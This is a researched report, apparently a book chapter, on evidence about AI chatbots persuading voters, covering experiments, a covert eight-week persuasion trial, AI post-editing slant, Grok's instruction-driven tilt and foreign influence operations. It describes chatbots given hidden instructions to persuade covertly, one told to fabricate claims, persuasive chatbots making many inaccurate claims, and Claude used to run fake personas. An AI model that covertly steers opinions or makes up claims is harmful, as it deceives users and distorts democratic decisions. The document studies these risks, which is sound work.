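Instructing the AI to supply facts made it more persuasive than any other strategy did. Two techniques that human campaigners regard well, moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening and sharing personal stories), were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

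### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. The model rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to pack in facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

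The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6, with 16% inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

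This doesn't mean that lies persuade better than facts. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a chatbot that has to give many facts will "run out of good ones". The researchers also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, since it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

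### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because they often have firm loyalties. In a Nature study published alongside the Science paper, Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots that promoted candidates before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main results for people who initially opposed the promoted candidate. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

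Chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot was promoting. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, they were more persuasive when discussing policy than personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In Massachusetts, the effect on views of a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also reached double digits. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few probably had settled views on psychedelics, which may explain much of the difference in effect. If so, chatbots have the most influence when voters know little about a contest.

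People can rate a candidate more warmly without changing their vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that roughly one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a different voting intention after the conversations. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Even a fraction of that shift would decide many close elections if it lasted until polling day and enough voters had such conversations.

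The chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. An AI model checked the claims, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same conclusion. All the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, so inaccuracies can occur even when the operator is honest.

### The contest against expert persuaders

A 2025 meta-analysis of seven early studies found AI and people about equally persuasive on average (described in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The human persuaders in such studies were often ordinary crowd workers, so a group at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute recruited more skilled ones for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The group ran 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions, without telling participants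 whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The first human team was 132 laypeople. The second was the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The third was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000, except in the lay group, where the bonus was £10.

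| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on the 0–100 scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No human persuader reliably beat the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to people.

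Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which chance could explain. The table pools the rounds to estimate the AI's effect. With a separate estimate for each round, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

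The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to reply at about their length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

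The AI therefore seems to persuade more because it can say more in the same time, not because it has any special skill with words. This is only partly reassuring, since an AI held to human speed still did as well as coached elite debaters, and an operator can run many copies of it. The set-up also handicapped the human persuaders somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a good file of facts could do both. The persuaders were also arguing with strangers, and someone's friend or doctor might do better.

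### Comparison with campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with video ads, which campaigns already use to reach millions of voters, in two experiments involving 19,145 people. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of participants who thought illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also raised the share opposed to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault blanked out the video on that issue, so the researchers estimated an ad's effect at 5.9 points by taking the result from an earlier experiment and adjusting it for differences between the samples.

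These effects are per exposure, and the chatbot took far more of each participant's time than the video did, writing a median of 614 words over seven exchanges. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether chatbots remain more persuasive than advertisements a week later.

The study complicates the explanation based on facts. Chen, Kalla and Le used the fact-heavy instruction from the Science study and found no overall gain in persuasion. In the second experiment, the instruction appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Opinions also didn't change more in conversations with more sources and numbers. They changed most when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call a representative. But the chatbot may have urged action only after people had already begun to agree, so the urging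 could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

The test with the slowed-down AI is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. But slowing a chatbot and shortening its replies reduces everything it does, including its calls to action. The number of claims a chatbot makes probably affects how much it changes people's opinions on policy, although not for every model.

### From opinions to actions

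In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a non-political chat. In the first experiment, it also led participants to give slightly more of their bonus to the organisation.

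Presenting facts about the issue was among the AI's best strategies for raising support but its worst for getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix strategies, including asking for small commitments and planning when and how to act, had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they had only 15 and eight conditions to compare, so they can't rule out a moderate one.

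The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. If a chatbot gets 10,000 real supporters to sign, the signatures reflect views those people actually hold, as the insurers' postcards did in 1985. But the number of signatures then depends heavily on which side has the chatbot, so officials who treat it as a measure of public feeling will overestimate that side's support.

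In the expert contest, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. However, a £1 bonus is easy to give away, and the canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work.

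### How long the effects last

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained in the Science study, and about a third remained in the American part of the Nature study. The expert contest had the longest follow-up, with participants rating the same policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

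Opinions seem to move back toward where they started, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect had kept fading at the rate measured in the first month, less than 2% of it would have remained after five months, but the expert contest found that about 14% did. The comparison is rough because the models and participants differed and the five-month estimate is imprecise.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't just be participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument for the two points that lasted but a weaker one for the eleven that didn't, some of which may have been politeness.

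The timing of a conversation could matter more to an election than its long-run effect. A shift that fades by two thirds in a month is still large on election day if the conversation takes place in the last week of the campaign. The same shift would matter much less in a slow effort to wear down trust in courts or electoral commissions, unless repeated conversations kept the effect going.

### Persuasion or manipulation?

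Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. By that standard, the Science and Nature studies mostly measured persuasion. Participants in both knew they were talking to an AI. Those in the Nature study also knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and many still changed their ratings. The petition study was less open, because the chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to get a signature. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

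Hiding that an argument comes from an AI may do little to make it more persuasive. Waldron describes another study in which an AI's arguments made people doubt conspiracy theories even when they thought the AI was a human expert, so the arguments apparently didn't depend on any special trust in machines. Posing as a human may help an AI start a conversation more than it helps the AI persuade, since Reddit users replied more often to Oda and colleagues' accounts when the accounts looked human.

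To pass as human in live chat, a chatbot has to slow down and shorten its messages, because no person writes 294 words in under a second. In the expert contest, participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like, but slowing it down also removed its lead over the best debaters. The constraint is weaker on forums, where long posts and slow replies are normal.

False claims are the more serious problem. Participants in the expert contest were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were associated with as much persuasion as accurate ones, and with as strong a feeling of having learned something. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Hardly anyone could check every claim at that pace, even though anyone could check a particular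 one. An operator who knows this and doesn't care which claims are true is deceiving people, even without planning any lies. A chatbot can also mislead people with accurate claims if it leaves out everything on the other side.

### Both sides can use it

The Nature study randomised which candidate a chatbot promoted, and the chatbots on both sides persuaded people. This suggests that rival campaigns with similar tools might largely cancel each other out, as their advertising often does. None of these experiments tested this possibility by having both sides argue with the same person.

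Opposing campaigns would not fully cancel each other out if one had better tools or fewer scruples. A campaign willing to make false claims can make more claims per minute. Downloadable models give small charities and local activists access to persuasive chatbots, but they also give foreign agencies access, and large organisations can pay for more conversations. Even if every campaign had equal access, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, the companies that build the models would still decide which positions the models argue for and how well. A company that slightly biased a popular chatbot would face no opponent in the conversation.

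These findings depend on people talking to the chatbot. The researchers paid their participants, assigned them a conversation and, in most cases, chose the subject. Someone at home can close the window, and people with little interest in politics may never open it. Rand calls getting people to engage a high bar to clear. The experiments therefore measure how well AI can persuade voters once it has their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested what happens in more ordinary use.

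## The eight-week test of a covertly persuasive chatbot

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were so far off the subject. A more careful owner could instruct a chatbot to favour one side only when a related subject came up, and users might take the slanted replies for ordinary answers. Millions of people rely on a handful of chatbots, so one hidden instruction could in principle reach a large part of the electorate.

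Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this danger by building a working assistant. They let voters use it as they liked, and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them. They published the results in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

### A working assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up and 3,160 stayed active enough to enter the experiment. The assistant could search the web, write code, make images and speak. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences to it. Everyone used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began, and their trust in it rose slightly.

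The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Few American politicians talk about it, so the researchers expected opinions to be easy to change. It also relates to jobs, money and automation, which gave the assistant more chances to bring it up than abortion or immigration would have.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups:

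- The covert group (1,422 people) had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against whatever view of basic income the person already held. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the point fitted naturally.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same assistant without the instruction.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their view.

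Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, all participants had agreed that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

### The shortage of openings

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across an argument about basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page. These changes helped raise the share to 60% by the end, but the other 40% never saw basic income mentioned.

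Even the 60% overstates how much the assistant argued. It sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking its assigned side, particularly when it was supposed to oppose the idea. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which it took that side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person over the eight weeks.

The table gives the effects on attitudes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the second row, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote and any other answer as a "no".

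| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation affected attitudes about ten times as much as the covert persuasion did. The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had registered in advance a test that looked solely for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. The effect on the hypothetical vote was indistinguishable from zero, as were the effects in all seven weekly surveys during the test.

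### Why the covert arguments did so little

A lack of exposure explains part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the estimated effect on the people the arguments reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Reaching everyone would have doubled the covert effect, but it would still have been only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Something else must account for the remaining difference.

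The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The timing also differed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while a covert remark could have been weeks old. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. Those people weren't a random sample, so this is only a hint, but it fits the rapid fading found in other persuasion experiments.

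A side experiment suggests that secrecy was not the obstacle, and that a chatbot with a concealed aim can change opinions when the conversation is already about the right subject. In July, before the main trial, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. Half got a version with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got one instructed to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) further toward that view than the balanced one did. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

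Participants' answers changed most on harm to young people and on whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. The effect on the latter, a second-order belief (a belief about what others believe), lasted longest and was about 0.1 standard deviations after eight weeks. Support for banning under-16s from social media did not change detectably. The researchers had not preregistered this side experiment. They compared a one-sided instruction with a balanced one, so the figures don't show how either differs from an ordinary chatbot.

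### Whether users would punish the owner

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues suggest that a company that slants its chatbot could lose customers.

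There is little evidence that covert persuasion drives users away. The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the payments gave everyone a reason to continue, so the message counts can't show whether paying customers would have left.

### Reach times effect

The total influence of a persuasive chatbot depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how far it moves them:

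change in public opinion = share of people reached × average change among them

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a mid-October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Of those surveyed, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. If a chatbot had moved each of them by 21 points, as in the open conversation, public opinion would have moved by about 1.7 points (0.08 × 21), more than three times Crowley's winning margin in Wisconsin.

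This figure is probably much too high. The 21 points come from a survey about an obscure policy, taken immediately after the conversation. People also had a particular policy to discuss, while voters who consult a chatbot mostly want information. Of the 8%, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That 40% is only about 3% of all adults. Voters also spread their questions across several companies' chatbots, and each company controls only its own.

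The experiment's design inflates the figure further. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so everyone it spoke to could move toward its position. An owner pushing one side of an issue would also be talking to people who already agreed. If they made up half the audience, the 1.7-point effect would shrink to about 0.8 points.

The 8% figure may also understate the reach. Many adults don't vote in midterm elections, and people who look up candidates are probably more likely to vote than people who don't. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters in a national poll in May planned to get political information from chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of all adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier.

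The next table applies the formula under several assumptions. The second row assumes that roughly a third of a chatbot's effect remains after a month, as other experiments found.

| Assumption | Share of US adults reached | Change among them (points) | Change in public opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation with everyone who asked about the 2026 elections | 8% | 21 | 1.7 |
| The same, a month later | 8% | 7 | 0.6 |
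| Open conversation with everyone who gets news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 21 | 3.2 |
| Covert argument with every chatbot user | about 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

None of these is a forecast. The 1 point in the last row is an average over the whole covert group, so it includes users who never encounter an argument. But the row assumes that ordinary users talk to a chatbot as often as people who are paid to, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about a quarter of Americans use one daily. The 1-point estimate is also so imprecise that the true result could be anything from slightly below zero to almost 2 points.

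### What people ask chatbots about politics

In one week of late September, 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, according to the company's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day. A chatbot's owner who wanted to influence a vote would therefore have the most opportunities just before it, when any effect would have the least time to fade.

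Most of those conversations gave a chatbot little excuse to recommend anyone. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of the September sample, or some 25 of 250,000 conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University in which 5 to 18% of queries to Grok and ChatGPT were political, but users asked for facts much more often than for judgements. In a March 2026 poll, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

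A chatbot's owner can still have some influence over users who ask only for facts, because the chatbot selects which facts to include. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Participants used an AI search tool that returned information slanted for or against the system, and the slant strongly affected their attitudes. Flattering the user had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

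Chatbots seem to persuade best when voters know little about a contest, and they may also have the most chances to persuade in such contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. An average across all elections would hide these differences between contests.

### How much reassurance the trial offers

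Velez and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's owner who wants to change opinions substantially has to argue openly, which is easier to notice and regulate. Their trial supports this for the restrained instruction they used. The trial is also the best available evidence that a chatbot's power to persuade in a survey experiment doesn't carry over to everyday use.

The study tested repetition much less than its eight-week length implies, though. The average person in the covert group met about one clear argument, and many of these arrived in the last three weeks. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but that was still fewer than two each, and they were no more persuaded. The researchers cancelled a second follow-up because the first effect was so small, so there is no evidence on how long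 it lasted, and the effect of a year of daily use is unknown.

An effect this small on an issue chosen because opinions on it are easy to sway suggests that covert remarks would do even less to change someone's view of Donald Trump. But many ballot measures are as unfamiliar as basic income, and the confidence interval allows for a shift of 3 points, which would decide a close vote.

A determined owner could also train a chatbot further instead of only adding a few lines to its instructions. Velez and colleagues didn't try this, but it made chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments. The owner could also persuade people openly. The open conversation was roughly ten times as effective, even though participants plainly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. To gauge how users might react to open persuasion, the researchers generated openly persuasive replies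 to 437 real messages. A model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert version higher 67% of the time, which suggests that open persuasion would annoy some users. An owner who cared more about a referendum than about a few weeks of customer satisfaction might accept that.

### Slant without a political conversation

The shortage of openings matters less when AI works on political text people are already writing or reading. Search engines, for example, now put AI summaries above their results, and 77% of American adults see them at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). A slant in these summaries need not come from the search company, since foreign operators also publish material for AI systems to pick up.

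AI can also slant what people say to one another. For more than two years, the professional networking site LinkedIn offered a tool for improving users' posts, which it withdrew in 2026. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested this kind of editing in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They asked nine language models to improve human-written posts about contested subjects while keeping each writer's voice and meaning. Software scored the opinion in each post before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

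The models tended to shift posts in the same direction whichever side the writer was on. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they edited against. The researchers left out of the main analysis any edited post that had changed sides, reasonably assuming that its writer would reject it. The remaining posts still made the writer's point, but more strongly or more weakly.

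A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict this slant. The two were only moderately correlated, and models that spoke favourably of atheism weakened the posts that defended it.

To see how such edits might add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. In each round, person i combines a starting opinion with the opinions that other people appear to hold:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

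Here xᵢ(t) is i's opinion in round t, λ is stubbornness (the weight people give to their starting opinion), Wᵢⱼ is j's influence on i, and f is what the AI does to an opinion before others see it. Suppose everyone uses the AI, everyone is equally stubborn and nobody has more influence than anyone else. If each edit moves an opinion a fraction s of the way towards the AI's own position, the final change in average opinion is the effect of a single round of editing multiplied by

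(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)s)

With λ = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.9. If public opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI's position is 0.60, one round of editing shifts the average post by 0.02, and opinion eventually settles at about 0.44. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier rises to 4.7. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI, the multiplier reached 8.9 under the most favourable conditions.

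As in *IO Factory*, Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the rule by which simulated people change their minds. Here, each person averages their own opinion with those their contacts seem to hold. The researchers did not measure any reader's opinion or how often writers accept an edit. A tiny slant may also remain tiny even after it is amplified many times.

### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether a platform can choose the direction of the slant. X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok to give background on a post. The researchers ran X's published instructions for this feature five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. This produced 1,170 short claims, and another AI model classified which side each claim supported.

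For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most of its claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated tests of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok backed anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance depended on a guideline that told Grok to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this result. The test covered only one subject and 78 posts, all from 2016, and did not examine how the explanations affected readers. But it shows that one line in a platform's instructions can tilt what users read about a political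 subject, even when no one asks the chatbot for its view.

Users of a tool of this kind supply the political subject themselves, whereas the assistant in the eight-week trial needed an opening to bring it up. The tool's reach could therefore be much larger, though its effect on each person is unknown. Editing tools also cause a problem even if they persuade no one. The posts come from real people with sincere opinions, not fake accounts, but passing through the same model makes them lean in a common direction that readers can't see. Readers who take the posts as independent evidence of public opinion will misjudge how strongly other people feel.

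## Foreign influence operations up to the 2026 US midterms

Foreign governments usually have to work through platforms and chatbots that belong to someone else, whereas the owner of a popular chatbot can slant its answers directly. Their aims concern security as well as politics. A foreign government that helps to defeat legislators who favour arming an allied country can weaken that country without fighting it. It could also use false majorities to convince people in one allied country that people in another no longer want the alliance. In a crisis, officials who can't tell whether a public panic is genuine may respond more slowly. An intelligence service with detailed files on officials also knows better whom to approach or pressure. The danger in a crisis is still hypothetical, but there is evidence that Russia has chosen targets by their views on Ukraine and that a Chinese company has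 kept files on foreign politicians.

### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues matched the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that appeared in their timelines from April to November 2016. These users gave their opinions in April and again just before the election, and later said how they had voted.

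The researchers estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their timelines. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

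Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. The estimated effect on Trump's vote share among respondents was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even at the top of that interval, Trump's share of the whole electorate would have risen by about 0.16 points (0.78 × 0.21) and his lead by about 0.33, less than the 0.77 points by which he won Wisconsin.

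The Twitter study is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't prove there was none. The researchers didn't randomly assign exposure, and 1% of the sample is only 15 people, so a few heavy users strongly influenced the estimates. For nearly all the opinion measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The eight-week chatbot trial found an effect of 0.034, so the Twitter study could have missed an effect several times that size.

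The study covered only Twitter posts. It excluded Facebook, shared images and videos, and hacking. It grouped abstention with other changes that helped Trump, so it has no separate result for turnout. It also did not measure trust in the election or what people believed other Americans thought, so the effect of manufactured consensus on such second-order beliefs remains untested for the best-studied foreign operation.

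### What AI changed

Older operations needed dozens or hundreds of people to write fake posts, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). With AI, much smaller groups can take part. In September 2026, US officials told Congress that a wider variety of actors, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, were running influence campaigns because AI tools had become so common (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*).

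Schroeder and colleagues cite research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

But the main obstacle in 2016 was getting posts seen, not writing them. Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in respondents' timelines, and almost all the others went practically unseen. By election day, 75 to 80% of exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. Thousands more accounts would achieve little if nobody shared their posts. AI helps more when it produces something that real people want to share, such as a fake video of a celebrity, or when a chatbot repeats a claim to someone who has asked about it, and both happened in 2026.

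### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, opened a link from a colleague and found internal documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he spent the night pasting Chinese text into a language model to work out what the documents were. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked the 399 pages.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow political debates, identify people to target, write material to suit them and post it through hundreds of bot accounts. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports, citing an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, that GoLaxy's database held detailed files on 170 Taiwanese politicians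 and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. GoLaxy's listed clients included a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against the island. The company also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress.

Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda is "operational, sophisticated" and already reshaping how people can manipulate opinion. The GoLaxy documents provide better evidence of surveillance than of persuasion. The New York Times reports that it is unclear from them whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. Most of the dated pages come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, when models were much weaker. The company acknowledged struggling to build convincing fake accounts without platforms noticing, and Doublethink Lab could confidently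 link only four accounts to it. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to promote praise of the government's policy, apparently with little effect. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

GoLaxy denies that it built a bot network or worked on elections, and says it is independent of the government. A state institution founded it, but Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. Some of the documents are sales pitches, so GoLaxy, like the consultants in the South Coast case, had a reason to exaggerate its influence. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a large Chinese industry of private firms like GoLaxy that monitor and manage public opinion, mostly within China, and warns against exaggerating or underestimating their impact.

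GoLaxy's files may be more useful for choosing targets than for tailoring arguments, since personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in experiments. The company claims that it sifted 180,000 Twitter users around the time China imposed its national security law on Hong Kong, and found about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. Benson (2026) warns in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that AI now lets a government build files on huge numbers of people and identify likely critics to silence before they protest. People who know this is possible may keep quiet even if no propaganda reaches them.

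### What companies report about the operations they stop

AI developers can see what an operator asked a model to do, and social media companies can see which accounts behave as a group. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes their threat reports as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics.

Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a firm that sold influence campaigns to clients with different political aims. The firm used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

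Threat reports cover only the operations that the companies caught. AI developers have no record of an operator that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. The reports also measure engagement rather than changes of opinion. Low engagement is still useful evidence, because a post can't directly persuade people who never see it.

### Fake celebrities and fake views

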